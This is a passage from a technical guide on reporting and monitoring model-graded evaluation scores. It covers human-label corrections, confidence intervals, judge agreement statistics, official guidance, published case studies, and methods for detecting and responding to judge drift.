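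> People would pass an estimated 50% of outputs (95% interval 44–56%, 200 human labels). The judge, [model and version], passed 60% (J = 0.60). It was last validated in November 2026* and was not used for tuning.*

A leaderboard can use columns instead:

| System | Corrected score | Raw score | Human labels | J | Last validation | Tuned against judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50% (44–56) | 60% | 200 | 0.60 | Nov 2026* | No* |
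| Another system* | – | 64% | 0 | – | Never | Unknown |

The second system has no corrected score because nobody has labelled its outputs. The leaderboard shouldn't use that system's raw score instead and then rank the two systems together. That would put a system with an unchecked 64% ahead of one with a checked 50%, and developers would learn that validating their scores lowers their rank.

### Fiedler's seven recommendations

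Fiedler ends the study of judge errors with a checklist for anyone who reports a model-graded score:

1. State what the score estimates and whether it is raw or corrected. If it is corrected, name the method.
2. Treat the score of one system and the comparison of two systems as separate tasks, since they need different calibration data and different checks.
3. Report the size of the calibration set and whether the systems shared it. Shared calibration needs a justification and can't be the default.
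4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of chance they include. In a comparison, keep each question's results paired when resampling.
5. Report sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
6. For a comparison, also report the difference in J between the systems, with an interval.
7. Weaken the claim when these figures indicate trouble.

The last item is partly a warning against picking whichever correction gives the most flattering result.

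The checklist concerns statistical estimation and omits several entries in the template: the agreement between people, the judge's version and prompt, the date of validation, and whether developers tuned the system against the judge. Without those entries, a report could follow all seven recommendations and still describe a judge that its provider has since replaced.

### Official guidance

The main American guidance still appears to be a draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments due by March 31. The practices are voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. An international best-practice document from July still cited the draft, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. NIST is also accepting comments until February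 2027 on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

The last part of AI 800-2 covers how to analyse and report results. It sets out three practices: analyse results statistically, share evaluation details and data, and report qualified claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to all three. It quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and supports the draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts. Both are valuable for model-graded scores, since outsiders with the transcripts and the judge's verdict on each item can have people grade a sample.

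The Princeton researchers also describe two sources of variation that the draft names: randomness in the model's answers and the choice of test questions. Neither includes the judge's mistakes, so an interval based only on these two would be the narrow one around the raw score.

Grading errors can also distort other published figures. When the Princeton group tested how well agents predict their own success, wrong answer keys in the τ-bench benchmark made some agents look overconfident on tasks they had solved. Almost all agents did better on a subset with the known grading errors removed. An LLM judge's errors could have the same effect, so a report should list every figure that depends on the judge's verdicts.

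The clearest official statement on checking graders is in *Best Practice*, a document for third-party evaluators that draws on the NIST draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are institutes in nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* says that automated scoring "should be validated against human judgements on a representative sample", and calls this one of the most important differences from human grading. It adds that evaluators "should also check for the bias and calibration of the grader." *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post from the UK AI Security Institute, says this is the network's first best-practice document.

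Neither sentence specifies a sample size or a level of agreement, and interpreting results is explicitly outside the document's scope. Evaluators therefore have an official reason to validate a judge but need to look elsewhere for guidance on using the result. The network also asks them to record every change they make while refining a protocol, why they made it and how it affected the results. For a judge, that record would show how many versions of the grading prompt the team tried before choosing one.

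Evaluators need to validate the judge on each system they compare, because its error rates can differ between systems. This applies even if they follow the network's advice to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model, which is meant to ensure that differences in scores come from the outputs and not from how they were graded.

### A report with intervals and a human range

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to the template in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They asked 14 models to solve scientific problems by proposing formulas. LLM judges then decided whether each formula was scientifically valid, whether it had the same structure as a hidden law, and whether a model could recite the published formula from memory.

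Five experts labelled 135 items for each judge without seeing its verdict or the name of the model. The paper prints the full instructions for the validity and structure judges and reports this agreement:

| What the judge decided | Exact agreement | Kappa, judge and experts' consensus | Kappa between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from memory | 89% | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.76 (range 0.62–0.88) |
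| Scientific validity | 92% | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.87 (range 0.82–0.91) |
| Recovered structure | 67% | 0.84 ± 0.05, weighted | 0.84 (range 0.74–0.90) |

Huang and colleagues correctly conclude that all three judges fall within the human range, though the validity judge is at the very bottom of it. Comparing the judges with a consensus also favours them a little, but the paper partly makes up for this by reporting each expert's individual agreement with the judge (kappas from 0.66 to 0.88).

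The sample deliberately included similar numbers of items from each of nine models and spread them across the judge's grades. It covers rare and borderline cases well but, as the paper acknowledges, the figures don't describe average agreement across the benchmark. Anyone using them to correct the published scores would first have to weight the items. Fifteen items per model are also far too few to show whether GPT-5.4-mini, which judged validity and structure, favours its own answers or those of other OpenAI models.

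Even so, a reader can use these figures to weigh particular claims. GPT-6 beat GPT-5.5 by 14.2 points on recovered structure, with an interval of 8.9 to 19.7 that reflects the choice of tasks but not judge error. On the structure scale, the judge matched the experts exactly on two thirds of items and was within one step (25 points) on 98.5%. If it is about as accurate on the whole benchmark, it could create a false 14-point gain only if nearly all its errors raised GPT-6's scores and lowered GPT-5.5's. At least part of the gain is therefore very likely real. On scientific validity, the gain was 1.1 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 4.9, which would not support a claim of improvement even if the judge were perfect.

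### A report with weak agreement

*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated JAMN Bot, a chatbot that helps university students postpone exams and runs on a compressed version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Three people and GPT-5.4 each rated its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. On correctness, GPT-5.4's average was 1.442 and the people's was 1.240. GPT-5.4 gave the same grade as the people's consensus on only 18 of the 43 answers, with a kappa of 0.144, while the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.60.

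The 1.442 reflects GPT-5.4's opinion of the answers and is very weak evidence of their correctness. The judge was also unnecessary here, because a judge can add precision only when it grades outputs that people haven't, and people had rated all 43 answers. The score to report for JAMN Bot is 1.240, with an interval that reflects the small number of questions.

The judge also missed most of an improvement. When the team ran the uncompressed model through a hosted service, the average correctness score from people rose by 0.19, to 1.434, while the judge's average rose by only about 0.04, to 1.481 over three runs. Farinas and colleagues rightly conclude that a university considering a compressed model should have people check its accuracy, because the judge understates how much accuracy is lost to compression.

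Their explanation is less well supported. Kappa for correctness was 0.463 on the uncompressed model's answers, and they suggest that agreement improves with answer quality. But they compared only two configurations, which also differed in the hosting service and the software around the model. With 43 items, each kappa is probably uncertain by about 0.2 either way, so part of the rise could be chance.

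The paper also ranks seven models by GPT-5.4's ratings, although people rated only one of them in the form that was ranked. GPT-5.4 came first in its own ratings, but its combined score was only 0.067 points above the next model's, and repeated runs of a single model differed by about 0.08. Two outside judges also ranked GPT-5.4 first. This makes the broad groupings more believable, particularly the smallest model's last place, 0.4 points below any other model, but it does not establish the order of the top three.

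The report is useful despite its weak judge because it publishes the figures a reader needs to discount the score. OpenAI's *GDPval* likewise reported how often its automated grader agreed with experts alongside how often the experts agreed with each other, though neither percentage shows whether the grader's errors favour any system.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

As the evidence about a judge gets weaker, the claim should move from the system to the judge. "The system is right half the time" describes the system. "The judge passed 60% of outputs" describes the judge, and it is true whether or not the judge is any good. The table gives wording for the running example and some variations on it:

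| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Fresh random labels, and the judge narrows the interval | "People would pass an estimated 50% of outputs (44–56%)." |
| Fresh random labels, but the judge adds almost nothing | "People passed 50% of a random sample of 200 outputs (43–57%)." |
| Labels for an earlier version only | "The judge passed 60% of outputs. We have not checked its errors on this version." |
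| Developers tuned the system against the judge and collected no new labels | "The judge's pass rate rose from 60% to 70% during tuning. We don't know whether quality improved." |
| No human labels | "[Model and version], using the prompt in the appendix, passed 60% of outputs." |

The qualification has to appear wherever the score does. If an abstract reports that a system "achieves 60% accuracy" and an appendix gives a J of 0.10, most readers will remember the 60%. Adding "according to an LLM judge" to the abstract helps only slightly, because it doesn't show how often the judge is wrong.

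The same applies to comparisons between systems. A team with separate labels for both systems can report the difference in accuracy and its interval. If it lacks those labels, it can report that the judge scored one system higher, but it should not call that system better unless the gap is much larger than any plausible shift in the judge's errors.

A weak judge may still help a team decide which outputs people should read first, if the outputs it flags are faulty more often than average. The report can describe that use and give the share of flagged outputs that were faulty, without presenting the pass rate as a measure of quality.

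### The cost of full reporting

Human labeling is nearly all of the work. Having two raters label the same 200 outputs takes 20 hours at three minutes per rating, or 400 hours at an hour per rating. RAND found that in several cases a simple autograder matched or beat nonexpert human graders with less than a thousandth of the time and money. That is a good reason to use a judge for most of the grading, but RAND had to compare the autograder with human graders to establish it.

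Each subgroup needs its own labels. Measuring a specificity near 0.70 to within ten points takes about 80 incorrect outputs in each subgroup, so four subgroups require about 640 labels if the system is right half the time. Most teams should choose one or two subgroups before they see any results, preferably ones where they have reason to suspect a bias, and present the rest as exploratory.

Openness also has risks. Publishing the test questions lets future models train on them, so the International Network suggests keeping questions or answers private. Publishing the judge's prompt shows developers exactly what the judge rewards. A team worried about these risks can publish the prompt and the four counts but keep the labelled outputs private, or show everything to an outside auditor. Privacy may also prevent the team from releasing transcripts of real conversations.

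The judge's version, its settings, the date of validation and the answer to the tuning question take minutes to write down. Even a team with no labels can publish them, so none of this is a reason to omit them.

### Why a universal kappa cut-off is hard to defend

Kappa depends on the share of correct outputs, how far people agree, and whether near misses earn partial credit, so judges of very different quality can have the same kappa. That weakens the case for a fixed rule such as "publish only if kappa is at least 0.80", although such a rule would be simple and would stop teams from talking themselves into accepting a bad judge.

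The two published reports show the problem with a cut-off of 0.80. It would reject the recall judge used by Huang and colleagues, which reached 0.77, although pairs of experts averaged only 0.76. It would accept their structure judge, which reached 0.84 and matched the experts' exact grade on two thirds of items. That rate of exact matches is fine for an average score but doubtful for counting how many laws a model recovered completely.

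No kappa threshold shows how far off a published average is. The JAMN Bot judge had a kappa of 0.40 on groundedness, meaning whether the university's documents supported an answer, so even a cut-off of 0.60 would reject it. Yet its average score of 1.667 was very close to the human average of 1.632, because its errors happened to cancel on those answers.

Fiedler similarly describes J and its stability across systems as "warning signals rather than acceptance criteria". A team can set a defensible limit for its own task by starting from the decision the score must support. In the running example, with a release threshold of 58%, PPI++ gives an interval narrow enough to make the decision and Rogan–Gladen doesn't, although both use the same judge with the same kappa.

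## Monitoring agreement and setting alerts

A judge's measured error rates apply to the judge, mix of outputs and human standard in place when the team collected its labels. If the team publishes a score every week or grades live traffic, any of these can change, and the old error rates may no longer be accurate.

Judge drift is a judge's loss of agreement with human labels over time, but researchers use the term for different events. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use it in *PromptOps* for a change in the outputs while the judge stays the same, whereas Yitao Li (2026) uses it in *Who Drifted* for a change in the judge itself. The two changes need different remedies, so anyone who reports judge drift should say which one happened.

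### Four causes of a changed figure

If the raw score in the running example falls from 60% to 54%, the system may have got worse, but there are other possible explanations. The table shows how four changes would affect the figures a team can track. The last column refers to an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with fixed human labels that the current judge grades repeatedly. At the start, the judge passes 60% of the anchors.

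| What changed | Raw score | People's pass rate, fresh outputs | Agreement, fresh outputs | Judge's pass rate, anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| The system got worse | 54% | 40% | 78% | 60% |
| The judge became stricter | 54% | 50% | 74% | 54% |
| The mix of outputs changed | 54% | 50% | 74% | 60% |
| The human standard rose | 60% | 40% | 72% | 60% |

In the second row, the judge's error rates are the same but only 40% of outputs are now correct. In the next two rows, the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.78. The provider may have replaced the judge, or users may have started to request a kind of output that the judge often wrongly fails. Tuning the system against the judge can also alter the judge's error rates by changing the outputs. In the last row, raters fail a fifth of the outputs they used to pass.

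A team can detect all four changes with fresh human labels, but can't use them to tell a stricter judge from a new mix of outputs. It therefore needs the anchors too, because only a change in the judge can alter its grades on fixed outputs. To detect a change in the human standard, the team can also have raters regrade some old outputs without telling them that the outputs are old.

Agreement alone may not reveal that a judge has changed, because judges with different rates of wrong passes and wrong fails can agree with people equally often. A team should therefore also track the judge's pass rate minus people's pass rate on the same outputs.

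### Weekly human labels at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix monitors its judges. A language model writes short messages that explain why the app recommends a title, and the judges decide which messages members may see. Every message must meet three criteria, each with its own judge. During a five-week test, the system produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week.

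Each week the team samples about 300 messages, with fixed shares from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those the system dropped. It gives newer titles extra weight. At least three people grade each message, and the majority verdict becomes the human label.

The team then scores the judge and every individual rater against those labels. It measures sensitivity, specificity and how often the judge rejects a bad message for the same reason people do. An alert fires if, on any of these measures,

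judge's score < raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The team applies this rule to the whole sample and separately to newly added titles, where a change in the catalogue would show up first. An alert triggers automatic retuning of the judge's rubric, and a person reviews the new rubric before release. No alert fired in the five weeks, so the team has tested the retuning only offline.

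The weekly reading was useful even without an alert. Raters found messages that met every criterion but were still confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared surface tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines for both the raters and the judges. Each revision improves the standard, but labels from before and after it aren't directly comparable.

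### Weaknesses of the Netflix band

A standard deviation calculated from three people is very unreliable. If the true spread between raters is 3 points, the estimate from three raters will usually be between 0.5 and 5.8 points, which puts the limit anywhere from 1 to 11.5 points below their average. If scores follow a normal distribution, a judge that performed exactly like a fourth rater would fall below the limit in about 11% of weeks on each measure, compared with about 2% if the average and spread were known precisely.

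Each rater also matches the majority more often than an equally accurate judge does, because the rater's own vote counts towards it. When the judge and the raters are each right 85% of the time, as in the earlier example, the judge matches the majority on 81% of outputs and each rater matches it on 87%. This gap makes false alarms more likely.

Disagreement between raters has the opposite effect. If three raters score 92%, 90% and 88% one week, the limit is 86%. Later, after an unclear change to the guidelines, they score 94%, 88% and 76%. Their average falls only to 86%, but the standard deviation rises from 2 points to 9, and the limit drops to about 68%. A judge whose score fell from 88% to 70% would then not trigger an alert.

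Kong and colleagues chose a band that widens so that the judge isn't penalised when a sample is hard for people too. The aim is reasonable, but a vague guideline or an untrained rater also widens the band. A team could address this with a separate alert for disagreement between raters and a fixed minimum for the judge. Without them, five weeks with no alert could mean that the judge was stable or that the band was too wide to detect a change.

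### False alarms from a fixed limit

A fixed limit doesn't change with the raters, but it still has to balance missed changes against false alarms. Suppose people label 200 new outputs a week and the judge's true agreement with them is 80%. The standard error of one week's measured agreement is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or 2.8 points. A limit two standard errors below 80% is 74.3%, so an alert fires when the judge agrees with people on 148 outputs or fewer.

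If true agreement falls to 75%, the count will be low enough to trigger an alert in about four weeks out of ten, so an alert will take two and a half weeks on average. If agreement doesn't change, the count will still be that low in 2.4% of weeks, which gives a 71% chance of at least one false alarm over a year of 52 checks.

The team can move the limit, pool the labels over several weeks, or do both:

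| Rule | Limit | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance that one check catches a fall to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 200 labels, two standard errors | 74.3% | 71% | 40% |
| Weekly, 200 labels, three standard errors | 71.5% | 12% | 14% |
| Every four weeks, 800 labels, two standard errors | 77.2% | 28% | 92% |
| Every four weeks, 800 labels, three standard errors | 75.8% | 2% | 70% |

All four rules need the same number of labels per year. The last one is probably the best choice for slow changes, although a fall that begins just after a check goes unnoticed for at least four weeks. A team can add the weekly limit of 71.5% for emergencies. That limit would catch a fall to 65% in the first week about 98% of the time, and the two rules together would have at most a 15% chance of a false alarm in a year.

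These figures assume the team knows the starting agreement exactly. If the 80% came from a calibration set of 200, the true figure could easily be 77%. The weekly two-standard-error rule would then fire in about 18% of weeks even if nothing had changed. Tracking more figures also adds false alarms. With ten independent figures and the same rule, at least one would trigger an alert in about a fifth of weeks.

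### How much a new judge version can change scores

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average grade changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same provider, sometimes up and sometimes down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 graded 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite graded 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

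*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of open models as judges of research proposals and found that newer versions were not consistently stricter, although many people expect them to be. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so anyone who read only the comments would have thought the judge was working. Its scores did not collapse in this way on code reviews, so a team has to test a new version on its own task.

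A newer or larger judge isn't always better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and found a robust gain only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They found no robust gain between successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models.

### Li's anchor method

Yitao Li designed a monitor that tries to tell a changed judge from a worse system while both are in use. A cheap judge grades every output, and a stronger judge grades a sample. From these grades, a system monitor looks for a fall in quality on any criterion within any topic. The anchors check the stronger judge:

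1. Before monitoring begins, people grade a fixed set of outputs, 200 in Li's main configuration. The judge grades them too, and the monitor records the average gap between its grades and people's on each criterion.
2. After every fifth output from the live system, the current judge regrades one anchor, chosen at random.
3. The monitor compares the new gap with the recorded average and updates a running total of the evidence that the judge has changed. It keeps separate totals for each criterion, and for harsher and more lenient grading.
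4. If any total reaches a preset limit, the anchor alarm goes off.

The running total works like a gambler's money. It starts at 1, and the monitor bets part of it on the next gap. For the test of harsher grading,

new total = old total × [1 + stake × (average gap − new gap)]

where the gaps run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and the stake depends only on earlier results. With a stake of 1, a gap that is 0.1 below the average increases the total by 10%, and one that is 0.1 above it reduces the total by 10%.

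If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the total has no tendency to grow. The chance of the total *ever* reaching some value L is then at most 1/L, by Ville's inequality. Five criteria with two directions each make ten totals. Li sets the limit at 100, so the chance that any total ever causes a false alarm is at most 10 × 1/100, or 10%, however often the team looks at the totals.

The timing of the two alarms determines whether a change is attributed to the system or the judge. If only the system alarm goes off, the verdict is that the system got worse. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within the waiting period after the system alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period was 50 outputs in some tests and up to 300 in others. The verdict is the same if both the judge and the system have changed, because a changed judge makes the system alarm unreliable.

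Li simulated streams of 1,200 outputs from two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries, with the change after output 300. There were 60 runs for each condition:

| Result | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Typical delay after the change | 498 outputs | 555 outputs |
| Stricter judge prompt correctly blamed on the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
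| False alarms on unchanged streams, anchor method | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |

The new judge was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which replaced the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave slightly higher grades. The monitor never flagged the system in response to this change, but the system monitor detects only falling grades, so a more lenient judge could hardly have triggered it. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered the grades. In half of those runs, the system had also got worse. The results in the table use the longest waiting period. With the shortest, the monitor wrongly flagged the system in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers and 5 of the 120 on summaries.

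The z-tests did badly because Li repeated them after every regraded anchor, about 240 times per stream. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the team runs it once, and each repeat raises that chance. Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, an older method for detecting changes, with its limit tuned on unchanged streams. It held false alarms to 8% and 3% but detected the new model in only 8% of runs on chatbot answers and 40% on summaries.

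### How many anchors are enough

With 50 anchors and one regrading every 20 outputs, Li's monitor detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on either dataset. When an artificial change made the judge much harsher, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 to 58 of every 60 runs. A team that acted on this result would have withdrawn a good product. The harsh grades reached the system monitor faster than the anchor monitor, so the wrong alarm went off first.

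Li reduced the number of anchors and the frequency of regrading at the same time, so the test doesn't show which matters more. Frequency probably does, since the evidence grows only when the judge regrades an anchor.

A team that suspects the judge model has changed versions can regrade the whole set at once and compare each output's old and new grades. This is efficient because the outputs are identical. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

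Pass-or-fail verdicts contain less information than grades, but pairing helps with them too. If sensitivity in the running example falls from 0.90 to 0.78 and the team regrades 200 anchors, half of them correct, about 12 passes will become fails. If random variation also reverses five verdicts in each direction, the team will see 17 changes from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. A split at least this uneven would have about a 2% probability if the judge hadn't changed.

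### What anchors miss

Jiapeng Li points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that an anchor set shows whether a judge is stable, not whether it is accurate on new outputs. In that study of coding agents, the judge GPT-6 Sol passed between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on the agent. The judge and its prompt stayed the same, so an anchor set would have shown no change when a team switched agents. A follow-up with eight configurations of another agent framework, OpenHands, again found that judges passed more failed fixes from stronger agents.

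Yitao Li's monitor has this weakness too, because its system alarm relies on the stronger judge rather than fresh human labels. If users start requesting a new kind of output that the judge wrongly marks as failing, grades will fall while the anchors stay the same, and the monitor will attribute the drop to the system. A "system" alarm therefore means only that an apparently unchanged judge is giving lower grades, and people still have to check whether quality fell.

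The monitor also pools the anchors from all topics, so it may miss a change in the judge that affects only, say, programming questions. The human labels can go out of date too. If a company changes its refund policy, a label that was correct last year may be wrong now, and a judge that follows the new policy will seem to have drifted.

Anchors can misstate the size of a change if they don't resemble the live outputs. Zhang and Yang built half of their 48 anchors to be clearly sound or clearly flawed proposals. Gemma 4 appeared 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors but only 0.11 stricter on a larger pool of proposals. The anchors understated the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. A team should draw its anchors at random from real outputs unless it needs to cover rare cases.

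### Recalibrating after the outputs change

If the outputs have changed but the judge has not, a new judge prompt may restore agreement. Kleinkop and colleagues tested this on German and English customer-service conversations from online shopping. People had rated each reply for bias, toxicity and personalisation, and the judge had to predict their average rating on a scale from 1 to 5. In each test stream of 500 replies, the distribution of human ratings changed abruptly after reply 214, while the judge model stayed the same.

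Programs rewrote the judge's prompt at six scheduled points, two of them after the change. Some rewrote the scoring rubric, and others chose examples for the prompt or added rules. The table shows how much smaller the judge's average error was than with the original prompt, on streams that began with low-rated replies. Each figure is the median of three runs, and a negative figure means the error was larger.

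| Judge and method | Just before the change | Just after | After one more rewrite | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten rubric | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, rewritten prompt, then examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 59% | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Gemma 4, examples only | 40% | 40% | 34% | 32% |

In the first row, the tuned prompt was much better than the original before the change and worse just after it, probably because it had become too specialised to the earlier replies. Across all the streams, all 12 combinations of judge and method were better than the original prompt again by the end, but most didn't regain their earlier advantage. No method worked best for both judges.

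The team also tried rewriting the prompt whenever the judge's recent error passed a threshold, instead of on a schedule. The most responsive version, which used the last 20 ratings and a low threshold, reduced the average error over the whole stream from 0.59 to 0.49 with one method and from 0.53 to 0.47 with another. Seven of the eight settings did at least as well as the schedule, and the least responsive setting was slightly worse with one method. Responding faster required more rewrites, which cost more.

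In these tests, the monitor received a human rating for every reply immediately. Most teams label a small share of their outputs and wait days for the results, so they can't respond that quickly. A window of 20 labels is also noisy, and a false alarm would cause an unnecessary rewrite of the judge's prompt that might make the judge worse. The evidence supports recalibrating after a confirmed change more than rewriting the prompt automatically after every bad week.

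### Responding to an alert

An alert shows that something may have changed, and the team should find out what before it alters anything:

1. Hold the score. Stop publishing new figures, or mark them as unvalidated and give the date of the last check. Don't withdraw the new version of the system yet, because the judge may be at fault.
2. Rerun the anchors. Grade the whole set at once, and check the judge's version, prompt and settings. Sunkavalli used 12 fixed essays for this purpose and found that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable partway through the study.
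3. Find the cause. If the anchor grades moved, the judge changed. If they didn't, have raters regrade some old outputs to see whether the human standard changed. If that hasn't changed either, compare outputs of the same kind from before and after the alert. A lower human pass rate within each kind points to a worse system, and a shift between kinds points to a new mix. Several causes can occur together.
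4. Relabel. Have people grade a fresh random sample of current outputs. If the standard changed, they need to relabel the anchors too.
5. Recalibrate. Estimate the error rates again, with labels kept out of any rewriting of the judge's prompt, and recalculate the corrected score. Netflix keeps the previous rubric so that it can go back to it.
6. Grade the same outputs with the old and new judges before joining their scores in one series.

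If the investigation shows that the system got worse, the team should report the lower score. If it finds no cause and a second sample looks normal, the alert was probably false, but the team should still record it, since frequent false alarms mean the limit needs to change.

When the cause is a new judge model, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls on the anchors, which checks for three problems in order. If more than half of the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates good outputs from flawed ones, the team shouldn't use the new judge. If the ranking of outputs changes more than it does when the same judge version grades them twice, the team should regrade everything with the new judge or keep the old one. If neither problem appears but more than 10% of decisions at the cut-off change, the team can adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

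The researchers set these thresholds after seeing most of their data. They then applied the audit to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and it indicated that an adjustment was needed. On a larger pool of proposals, the two models disagreed on 33% of decisions before the adjustment and still disagreed on 19% after it. An adjustment can align the averages but leave many individual verdicts different.

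Joining two series without an overlap can create a false trend. Sunkavalli calculated that if a school switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, its students' average would fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores reduced the false drop to 0.1 points on average, although the error for a single school could still be about 13 points in either direction.

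The difference between two judges' pass rates can change with the system's accuracy, so subtracting a constant is not enough to make them comparable. In the running example, the original judge passes 60% of outputs and the stricter one passes 54%. If the system's accuracy rose to 80%, the difference would grow from six points to almost ten, because the stricter judge wrongly fails a larger share of correct outputs and there would be more correct outputs. Correcting each judge's scores with its own error rates avoids this problem and puts both series on the scale of human labels.

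The old judge may no longer be available when a team needs to compare it with a new one. If the team has kept the graded outputs and the old judge's verdict on every anchor, it can still compare the two by running only the new judge. Without those records, the chart should show a break and start a new series.
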